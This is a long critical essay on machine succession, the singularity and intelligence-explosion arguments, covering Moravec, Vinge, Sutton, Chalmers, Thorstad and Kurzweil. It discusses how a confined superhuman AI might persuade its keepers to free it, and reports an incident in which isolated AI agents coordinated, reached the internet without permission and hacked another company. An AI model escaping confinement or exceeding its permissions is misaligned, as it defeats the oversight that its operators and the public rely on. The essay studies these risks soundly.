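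The two views differ most clearly when the original survives. Moravec imagined a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends the pattern to two receivers. He held that both arrivals are at first the same person, and that if one dies immediately, nobody has been lost. But if both live for a year, he thought, killing either one would be the murder of a unique human being.

The same rule applies to a scan that leaves the original unharmed. Moravec joked in the 1986 essay that someone should dispose of the old body properly. But an original who is conscious after the scan has already begun a separate life. Moravec would say that this person's death loses only a few minutes of experience, because the copy has all the rest. That might console the family, but the copy is already awake across the room, so the original has no reason to expect to wake up as the copy.

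The slow operation makes this difficulty harder to see because it destroys the original along the way. In *After Life*, each disconnected layer goes on receiving signals and reacting until the surgeon removes it. If the surgeon instead left every layer in place and switched off the electrodes at the end, a whole working brain would presumably regain control of its body, and two people would claim the same name. A copy could therefore preserve everything that a person's friends and colleagues value, but pattern identity only assumes that it gives that person a future. Moravec blamed such doubts on an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when everybody had one body, but even if he was right about where they came from, that doesn't show they are mistaken.

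Even the pattern would not last long. Moravec expected transferred minds to run a thousand times faster, postpone boredom, and borrow other people's skills and memories until most of what they remembered had happened to someone else. He later remarked that a mind adapted in this way could "in no sense" still count as human, and Filiss used the remark against him in *Uploading*.

Moravec accepted the point and built on it. He argued in 1986 that competition reshapes every survivor in the long run, so it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or alongside copies of people. This argument took him from personal survival to succession by machines that were never people. But it seriously weakens his case, because if competition shapes the successors regardless of where they started, they won't keep human values either. It also ignores everything that happens before then,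 which could be millions of years of lives going well or badly.

### Weizenbaum's attack

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, thought the idea of a person as information was itself dangerous. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Platt reports that Weizenbaum called Moravec's *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum also accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution" to the question of humanity. In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen asked him to justify the comparison.

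Weizenbaum refused to argue about whether such machines were possible. He thought they were many generations away at the earliest, but that people's picture of themselves was already changing. Nazi propaganda had portrayed Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them. He feared that Minsky's phrase "meat machine" and Moravec's contempt for the body would likewise erode respect for people until humanity's disappearance seemed bearable. He accepted that scientists need models of people as information processors, but he objected to the claim that people are nothing more than that.

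The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because "vermin" singles out a group and exempts the speaker, while pattern identity applies to everybody, including Moravec, and makes each mind worth great trouble to save. Weizenbaum's fear is better read as a prediction about how the idea would affect people who believed it, though his evidence was the history of a different metaphor. The prediction could come true even if the idea were correct.

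He also argued, without reference to the Nazis, that every human being is the product of a particular life in a particular society, so a machine, having a different history, will never be human however well it imitates one. This seems right about a robot built in a factory, but it is less decisive about a copied person, who would remember a childhood in detail without having had one.

### Descent, and what the children would inherit

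Moravec told Platt that robots would not mean human extinction, any more than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. But parents die knowing that there will still be people, which the last humans could not know if machines were their only heirs. In Moravec's own scenario, those humans might also die of something other than old age.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award in 2025, now makes the family argument most prominently. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable:

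1. No government or organisation runs the world on humanity's behalf.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

None of the four steps addresses whether the outcome is good, and Sutton acknowledged that it could be bad, but he still encouraged people to think positively about it. He thought people could choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or to decide that the machines are "not us" and be horrified. If so, kinship gives nobody a reason to welcome the machines, since a person could just as reasonably choose the horror. Patel accepted the family comparison but denied that it was reassuring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them.

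Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an extract from a *Wall Street Journal* article, quotes Sutton asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaves. They wouldn't, but they can rely on the child having a human nervous system, craving company, and spending years among adults who are stronger and know more, without an engineer having to arrange any of this.

Moravec thought the machines would inherit values through their initial programming, as a child develops from its parents' DNA. *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes traits that almost any goal would produce from those that need a special cause. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips would still study physics, because that would help it make them, but it might have no use for music.

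Patel therefore wanted people to give AIs sound values deliberately, as parents try to do with children. Sutton asked whether any values are universal. Patel thought not, but said parents still manage to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. That is a fair answer to the worry about agreement, but it implies that machines won't have human values merely because humans made them. Minsky had asked in 1994 who should decide the attributes of the mind-children, and left the question open.

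### Whether greater minds would make a better world

Sutton also asked Patel's listeners to take the universe's point of view. In his account, dust formed stars, then planets, then life, which is now producing designed intelligence. People reproduce without understanding how minds work, he argued, but designers could understand and improve what they make. Patel doubted that anyone fully understands the AIs now gaining power. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* includes an older example of this cosmic argument. The physicist Max Tegmark recalled that at a party in 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Disease can be natural too, so the claim that digital life is desirable needs a separate argument.

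Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He told the *Journal* that the permanent home of all moral value won't be "opposable thumbs", but few people disagree with that. More serious opponents think that the people now alive matter, and that replacing them with something better doesn't compensate them.

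Faggella's test also requires people to judge the worth of a mind far beyond their understanding, and an unworthy mind might be very good at seeming worthy. He does invite sceptics on to his podcast, and in *Terrence Deacon* he interviewed an anthropologist who calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence".

The claim that more minds are better supports adding machines to the world, but it supports removing people only if they occupy something the machines could use better. Moravec himself stressed to Platt how big the universe is.

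All of this assumes that the successors would be conscious. If they had no experiences, nobody would be there to enjoy their civilisation, however brilliant it was. Moravec told Blair that a robot needs a model of other minds to predict what they will do. If it applied the same model to itself, it would describe itself as afraid or loving, and he thought this came "very close to human consciousness". When Platt raised the sceptics' case, Moravec asked how anyone could prove that a robot which seems conscious, and claims to be, is not. Minsky thought the sceptics' proofs all assumed a magical spark with no detectable properties. He believed that human thought instead has hundreds of ordinary ingredients, which machines could also have.

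These replies show that nobody has ruled out conscious machines. But before handing over the world, people would need some confidence that the machines are conscious, because if they were wrong, there might be no conscious beings left. The brain-transfer story shows at best that a close copy of a human brain would be conscious, and most successors would not be close copies. *Should The Future Be Human?* observes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves and that existing AIs have nothing resembling them, though nobody knows whether that matters.

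### The people who never agreed

When Platt asked about people who don't want any of this, Moravec first answered that "they'll get used to it!" He then said that the market would give them a choice, since nobody has to buy a robot cleaner or upgrade to a cleverer one. But a household that buys a robot cleaner has not thereby agreed to the end of human control, and neighbours who refuse to buy one get the same future. The later robots in Moravec's sequence would also explain to their owners why some of their wishes were unwise, which makes each new choice less independent than the one before.

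Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, but he also warned people against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first. It is hard to see how succession can be both voluntary and inevitable. At most, people could choose how it happens. Sutton also said that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments, which is true but is a poor reason for them to give up the influence they do have.

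When Minsky tried out his ideas on several groups, at least three-quarters of the audience seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough. His scientist friends, however, wanted centuries more. Minsky found it worrying that so many people were resigned to dying. The polls were informal, but they suggest that the people planning for humanity to leave biology behind had unusual wishes.

### The religious reading

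In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, found in these books three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies so that they can live there. In Moravec and Kurzweil, the alienation comes from a brain that learns slowly and then dies. Cyberspace is the new world, and people enter it as software. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) added the resurrection of the dead by simulation and the conviction that all this is inevitable and good. Moravec, who was raised a Catholic, admitted to Platt that his ideas about resurrection were in some ways close to those of early theologians.

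As a contrast, Geraci offered Japan, where robots could join the existing world without anybody expecting it to end. Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, attributes spiritual power to rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When the first industrial robots arrived, Shinto priests often performed rites in the factories.

A resemblance to scripture can't show that a forecast is false, and Geraci said that these promises influence public debate whether or not they are plausible. Resemblances are also easy to find, since medicine too starts from failing bodies and hopes for better ones, and that is no reason to reject vaccines. But if several writers took their plot from the same tradition, their shared confidence counts for less as evidence. The comparison also draws attention to the step from "this will happen" to "this is good". Someone who believes that God directs history can take that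 step, but growth in computing power doesn't show that the outcome will be good.

### The quarrel in 2025 and 2026

The dispute has since moved into the AI industry. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reported on an invitation-only "Worthy Successor" symposium at which Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could be "just a tool for us". The article called the movement "AI successionism" and defined successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to restrain the machines or even align them with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. It argued for a new humanism to oppose the movement.

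The philosopher Émile Torres considers the label "successionism" too narrow. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many people in the industry reject successionism but still want posthumans to replace the biological species, provided they are "extensions of us". *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) compared such hopes to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres's example was the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated at length when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then called for people to transform their whole bodies and minds. People who accept pattern identity will think Torres has confused survival with extinction, while those who reject it will see little difference between the two camps. Both groups could agree that it matters whether people who decline the transformation may stay as they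 are.

Some statements are too short to classify. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post of 5 October 2026 in which Elon Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, but Musk did not mention what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

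In a milder position, humans would survive but give up control. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, which would then direct the future. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supported this. Williams replied that their support was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders had been more explicit. He also cited the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though this is one critic's figure and depends heavily on what counts as support.

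*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a developer at a large AI laboratory who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everybody dying. Moravec, who thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children, would have found this view gloomy. The developer accepted the handover because he believed that nobody could now stop superintelligence. If he is wrong about that, he has no reason to accept it.

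## Vinge: a sudden runaway in intelligence

Moravec expected robots to take about forty years to overtake people, which left time for pensions, votes and laws. Vinge doubted that anyone would have that long. His 1993 paper is about the Singularity, the arrival of the first intelligence greater than human.

Vinge saw four ways for such an intelligence to appear:

1. Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
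2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
3. People and computers become so closely connected that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

The variety of routes gave him confidence, since only one has to succeed. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware progress could block all three.

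### Why progress would speed up

Vinge used an analogy with evolution to support his assumption that each generation of greater minds would arrive sooner than the last. Natural selection tests a new design through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine the results of an idea and discard a bad one without trying it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that computers running such mental trials at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

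Robin Hanson, the economist who also challenged Moravec about hardware, organised a debate on these claims in 1998. He wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge answered them before an open discussion on a mailing list.

In a message to the list, Hanson read the analogy as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster, and offered two counterexamples. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster. During the twentieth century, computers became vastly faster, but the world economy's growth rate did not increase much.

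The first counterexample shows that other things, such as language or a larger population, can also speed up progress, and Vinge did not need to deny this. The second is more awkward for him, but he was writing about machines that take over the whole job of research, and computers in that period did only small parts of any project. A person still had to think of the experiment and interpret the results, and was no faster at this than before.

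The analogy is also weak because a simulation can only be as good as the knowledge that goes into it. Nobody can work out by thought alone how a new drug will affect the liver, so even a very fast mind would often have to wait for an experiment.

### The arithmetic of runaway

Good's argument did not specify whether each generation of machines would take less time to design than the last, or how much less. That depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose each machine designs twice as fast as its own designer did, and the first machine takes 24 months to design. If the work never gets harder, each generation takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many generations fit into 48 months.

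If each improvement instead needs twice as much work as the one before, every new machine works twice as fast on a job twice as big. Each generation then takes 24 months, and progress does not accelerate. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

| Work needed for each new doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by successive generations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Endless generations within 48 months |
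| 1.5 times as much | 24, 18, 13.5, 10.1 | Endless generations within 96 months |
| Twice as much | 24, 24, 24, 24 | Steady doubling |
| Three times as much | 24, 36, 54, 81 | Progress slows down |

Vinge's argument depends on one of the first two rows. Hanson thought the work would grow because people make the easiest improvements first. He pointed out that engineers had used ever better computers for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips had become harder to design. That history seems to match the third row.

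Delays that intelligence cannot shorten also matter. If every generation needs at least one month for manufacturing, the gaps in the first row shrink towards one month and stay there. A doubling every month would still be astonishing, but an unlimited number of generations would no longer fit into a fixed period.

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out the general rule. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation economists commonly use, in which *A* is the machine's ability and *k* is a constant:

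*rate of improvement = k × A<sup>p</sup>*

Ability grows exponentially if *p* is 1, but goes to infinity at a definite date if *p* is even slightly above 1. Ord showed that this sharp divide comes partly from the choice of equation. If the rate of improvement is *A* × log *A* instead, ability eventually outgrows every exponential curve but stays finite at every date. He also showed that, however large the improvements are, ability cannot reach infinity by a definite date unless the time for each generation falls rapidly towards zero.

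Ord doubted that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity, and Vinge certainly did not. In his replies to the 1998 commentators, Vinge said he meant the word "singularity" to suggest a place where a simple model fails. The minimum delay is more of a problem for his suggestion that the world might be unrecognisable within a day or two.

### Fast change and unknowable change

In his replies, Vinge also reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring kinds of progress harder for people to understand than anything before. Neither claim is about speed, which he now called "a plausible side effect". The 1993 paper had combined speed and mystery in the image of an "opaque wall across the future".

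Suddenness and unpredictability do not imply each other. A nuclear explosion is over in a fraction of a second, yet physicists can predict how much energy it will release. A superhuman mind that took a thousand years to transform society might baffle everyone throughout. Speed does make prediction harder in practice, because people have less time to learn from the early stages, but forecasters still need a separate argument for each claim.

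The commentators attacked Vinge's claim about unknowability more often than any other. He had suggested that people would understand superhuman minds no better than a goldfish understands people. Hanson replied that people, unlike goldfish, can think abstractly, and so could grasp at least the outline of a greater mind. Nick Bostrom argued that if people chose the values of the first superhuman machines, those values would be some guide to what the machines would do. He added that if nothing could be known, nobody would have reason to prefer one way of starting the Singularity to another.

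Bostrom's last point is serious for Vinge, who thought that people could still influence how the runaway began. Vinge admitted that he had no decisive answer to Hanson and found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. On that view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. Yet in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to stronger language and wrote that later events were as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

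The milder claim is easier to defend, but Hanson thought it had little substance. He concluded, in a remark Lorrey (1998) quoted in a reply to the list, that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, most thoughtful people would accept that such minds might appear and transform the world within a billion years. Vinge's forecast was radical because it put the first superhuman machine within decades and the transformation within a few years after that. Vinge's only support for the second interval was the analogy with natural selection.

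### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would reach a human insight. He thought it would not unless someone also rewired it.

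Vinge was vague about what strong superhumanity would be like, but expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought familiar ideas of good and evil might not fit them, because those ideas assume separate minds that change little and communicate slowly. Even a person who became immortal would face a similar problem, since a mind that never grew would start repeating itself after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might eventually feel little connection with the person it had once been.

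The line between the two kinds is less clear than the dog example suggests. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a reply to critics of his 2010 article on the subject, imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. He thought it would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs, even if it used no new kind of thinking. Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate, thought speed mattered less. He argued that fast minds would still have to wait for experiments and for slower people to cooperate, and that human-level intelligence had not yet enabled scientists to make themselves much cleverer.

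### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment about weak superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house, able to exchange only limited messages with masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master spends one minute reading a message, the prisoner waits almost two years for the reply. Vinge was sure that a prisoner with so much time would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set it free.

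The arithmetic is less decisive than it looks, because the confined machine has plenty of time but very little information. It can learn about its masters only as fast as they write. They can limit the messages, erase its memory every evening or switch it off. But each precaution makes the machine less useful, and people who have spent a fortune on a superhuman adviser will want to take its advice, which would let it affect the world outside.

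A recent incident gives Vinge some support. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through an improvised message board, accessed the internet without permission and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. They were far less capable than the machines Vinge had in mind. The incident shows that one company's precautions were too weak, but stronger ones might have worked.

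Chalmers thought that somebody would probably build an unconfined superhuman machine eventually, so it would be better if the first one was benign. That would require good values or rules inside the machine, as in Moravec's law-abiding companies. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous models. This assumes that safety always reduces ability. A customer might well prefer a machine that reliably follows instructions, at least while people can still check whether it does.

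### Who would be in charge

Vinge did not name a winning country, company or project, and his four routes lead to different rulers. A computer might dominate, or a network that includes its human users, or people with improved brains. In a later message to the 1998 mailing list, he ranked these possibilities but called it foolish to bet on them.

Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden transition, or "hard takeoff", through systems of many small connected computers. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Amplified humans tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as a single organism. Vinge expected Metaman to arrive gently. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he defined such a "soft takeoff" as a transition that takes years, perhaps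 with people still arguing about when it began and ended.

In most of these futures, unaltered people lose control but do not necessarily die. Vinge feared extinction less than a world that still had uses for human-level minds. Such minds might be components of larger ones, some doing nothing but processing signals. Others might seem very human, but with a devotion to their work that would put a person in a mental hospital today. These minds would not have to have human bodies, but they might be the closest thing left to humanity.

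The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested in the 1998 debate that superhuman machines might have little interest in what people care about and might coexist with people as people do with bacteria. Vinge found this plausible but worried about second-rate superhuman minds that would be stuck in the same places as people.

In a short 1996 essay attached to his replies, Vinge wrote that bacteria swap genes so freely that the losers of a competition often contribute to the next solution. Similarly, when a company fails, its employees take what they know elsewhere. Minds that could merge might compete this way too, with the losers still taking part. Moravec described much the same process among his Exes, but called it being eaten. Whether the loser has died depends on how much of a mind must stay together for someone to survive.

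### Amplifying people instead

Vinge's favourite alternative to building a separate mind was intelligence amplification, or raising human ability through computers, networks and links to the brain. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind, and engineers could add to people without first understanding them completely. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

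Most of the projects Vinge proposed were modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of humans and computers. Programs that advise managers could also take guidance from them. Office networks could make a group more effective than its individual members, though he warned that in politics such software would strengthen whoever wrote the rules. He expected the internet to progress fastest and thought it might reach the Singularity before anything else did.

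Direct links to the brain would be harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel without giving up an existing one would be harder still, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

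Vinge had hoped amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, because people would take part in the change themselves, but he ended up unsure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind designed from scratch might be much gentler.

The worry about an elite is more convincing than the hope about designed minds. Greater ability would let a few people act on motives that others now hold in check, and history has many examples of such motives. But a mind designed without human aggression might be either gentle or indifferent to people, while an amplified person would at least begin with some human sympathies. Vinge's best case was still that humans would "become their own successors" and treat unaltered people well.

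### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers's 2010 article rebuilt the case as a chain of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they rejected. His reply restated it:

1. There will be AI at the human level.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI above the human level, which he called AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, as far above the cleverest humans as humans are above a mouse.
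4. So there will be AI++.

Each step holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors could stop them. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI, and by "soon" he meant within decades. His conclusion could therefore be true even if nothing like Vinge's sudden event happened.

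Chalmers supported the first premise mainly by arguing that a brain could be simulated in enough detail. For the second, he argued that people can usually improve a method once they have it. The third depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a machine's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. A machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent could then build one that is 10 per cent more intelligent again, and enough repetitions would produce superintelligence.

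The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the increases might shrink. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each increase to be at least some fixed size, and that McDermott was therefore rejecting the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had no proof of the thesis. He suspected that the whole argument depended on it, so he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

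Chalmers relayed a good parody of the intelligence explosion argument. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at teaching people to teach, could train even better teachers and set off a "teaching explosion". No such explosion has been observed. Chalmers thought that brains might limit how much teaching can achieve, whereas AI designers might not face that limit. This is a fair difference, but machine design may still have limits of its own.

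David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* later examined the proportionality thesis closely, as Chalmers had wanted. Chalmers's 2010 article had cited Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replied that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries still remained, cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He added that the example concerns design skill, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did.

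Thorstad argues more broadly that good ideas become harder to find. In 2014, a unit of research effort did only an eighteenth as much to sustain Moore's law as it had in 1971. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Growth can also stop accelerating, as human population growth did. In 1960, a well-known model fitted to past population growth projected that the number of people on Earth would reach infinity in 2026.

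All this makes a long runaway less plausible, but the argument leaves out growth in research effort. Chips kept improving under Moore's law because companies kept spending more on research. Self-improving machines would also add research effort, so the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

### How it might not happen

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the runaway would not happen, and he expected any such failure to come from software. In his 1998 replies he invented "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum performance of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount to performance, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. He did not claim that the law was true and admitted that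 he had not said how to measure performance.

Thorstad cites evidence that looks much like Vinge's invented law. Across chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, researchers found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. But this result depends heavily on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithmic, since every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to an opponent's by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore improving exponentially when measured by that ratio.

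Vinge's 2007 talk described a scenario in which the Singularity never happens. Large software projects fail so badly that their owners have to abandon them. Customers then stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use properly, and Moore's law ends without reaching any physical limit. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking what happened to the Singularity. Later generations call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams".

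He sketched three futures after that. In one, the great powers return to nuclear confrontation and perhaps fight. In another, the population gently declines and everyone becomes prosperous. In the third, which he thought much more plausible than the prosperous one, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

Vinge also said in 1998 that the Singularity was probably on its way if engineers stopped specifying every step of their largest programs and turned to unpredictable, more biological methods. Such a shift would count against his own story of failure. This sign has appeared, since today's leading AI systems learn from data and their makers often cannot predict what they will do.

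### Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Researchers have recently developed Vinge's general claim into a narrower theoretical one that they can partly measure. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed, each improvement lets the same chips do more research, which produces further improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could overcome diminishing returns.

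The contest depends on the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if this number is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In the earlier table's terms, each doubling of efficiency would then need about 1.4 to 1.8 times as much work as the last and take about 72 to 89 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

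These figures are uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out that plausible estimates fall on both sides of 1, and that researchers have only poor measures of the effort put into past research and the progress it produced. The estimates also describe the past, so they cannot rule out Thorstad's prediction that returns will eventually fall.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and clever ideas may not make up for having too few chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In its basic model, the two are good substitutes, so large numbers of automated researchers could keep progress going. In a second model, which accounts for the growing scale of the largest AI systems, they are poor substitutes and the explosion stalls. Chan and colleagues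 think the evidence cannot yet settle which model is right, since small experiments only sometimes predict how large systems behave.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the usual model of an intelligence explosion for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from its efficiency, the amount of research it does with a given amount of computing. Increasing only the share spreads the same chips over more tasks. A lasting explosion also needs greater efficiency, which acts like growth in the population of automated researchers.

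Time may be the hardest limit to avoid. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading system can take three months or more. If every generation needed a training run that long, Ord's minimum delay would apply, and a runaway could not happen in a day or two. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing system after its main training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

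Ord adds that many of these models are about efficiency and therefore describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more work. That is close to Vinge's weak superhumanity. The models largely leave out the possibility that machines would also develop better kinds of minds, which Ord thinks could make progress faster than it is in the models.

In *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and his co-author thought it about 60 per cent likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten. In one of their scenarios, AI researchers think 120 times as fast as people, although they put little faith in the exact numbers. At that speed, a machine would do about four months of human thought in a day, compared with 2,700 years in Vinge's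 example.

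## Kurzweil: people merging with their machines

Vinge treated intelligence amplification as one of several routes to greater minds, and was ultimately unsure whether it was safer than the others. Kurzweil based his whole forecast on it. He agreed that machines would overtake the unaided brain and keep improving, but he expected people to put the machines in their own brains. His forecast combines a claim about the pace of technology, which he called the law of accelerating returns, with a claim about who will possess the resulting intelligence, and he could be right about the pace but wrong about who will possess the intelligence.

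### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, derived the law from a general view of evolution. In shortened form, the premises are:

1. Evolution uses the best methods of one stage to create the next.
2. Its rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do its returns, such as speed or value for money.
3. A process that becomes more effective attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.
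4. Technology is an evolutionary process that continues the biological one.
5. Any particular method improves exponentially only until it exhausts its potential. A new method then takes over and the growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits would take over.

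The chart is good evidence that computing became cheaper at an increasing rate for ninety years, through four changes of technology. It is weaker evidence for a law, because nothing in the theory guarantees that a new method will be ready when the old one reaches its limits. Kurzweil also said that the law applies to all technology, yet airliners fly no faster than in the 1960s. He could fairly answer that extra speed stopped being worth its cost, but then progress depends on what customers will pay for, which can change.

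*The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the argument back to the origin of life. A chart plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. The gaps shrink from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall roughly on a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. To show that he had not picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got the same line.

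The chart's result comes partly from how the chart is constructed. An event a thousand years ago cannot have a gap of more than a thousand years after it, because the next event on the list has already happened. People also remember more of the recent past, and combining fifteen lists does not remove this bias if all of them share it.

Even if the trend is real, it may not continue. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, agreed that very simple mathematical functions describe the acceleration surprisingly well. But he took the point where the curve goes to infinity as a sign that the trend is about to bend and progress will then slow. The same history therefore supports opposite forecasts, and the choice between them depends on what is driving the acceleration.

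### What the equations assume

Kurzweil offered a model of what drives it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the same book, *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model starts with two assumptions, in which *a* and *b* are constants:

*V = aW*

*dW/dt = bV*

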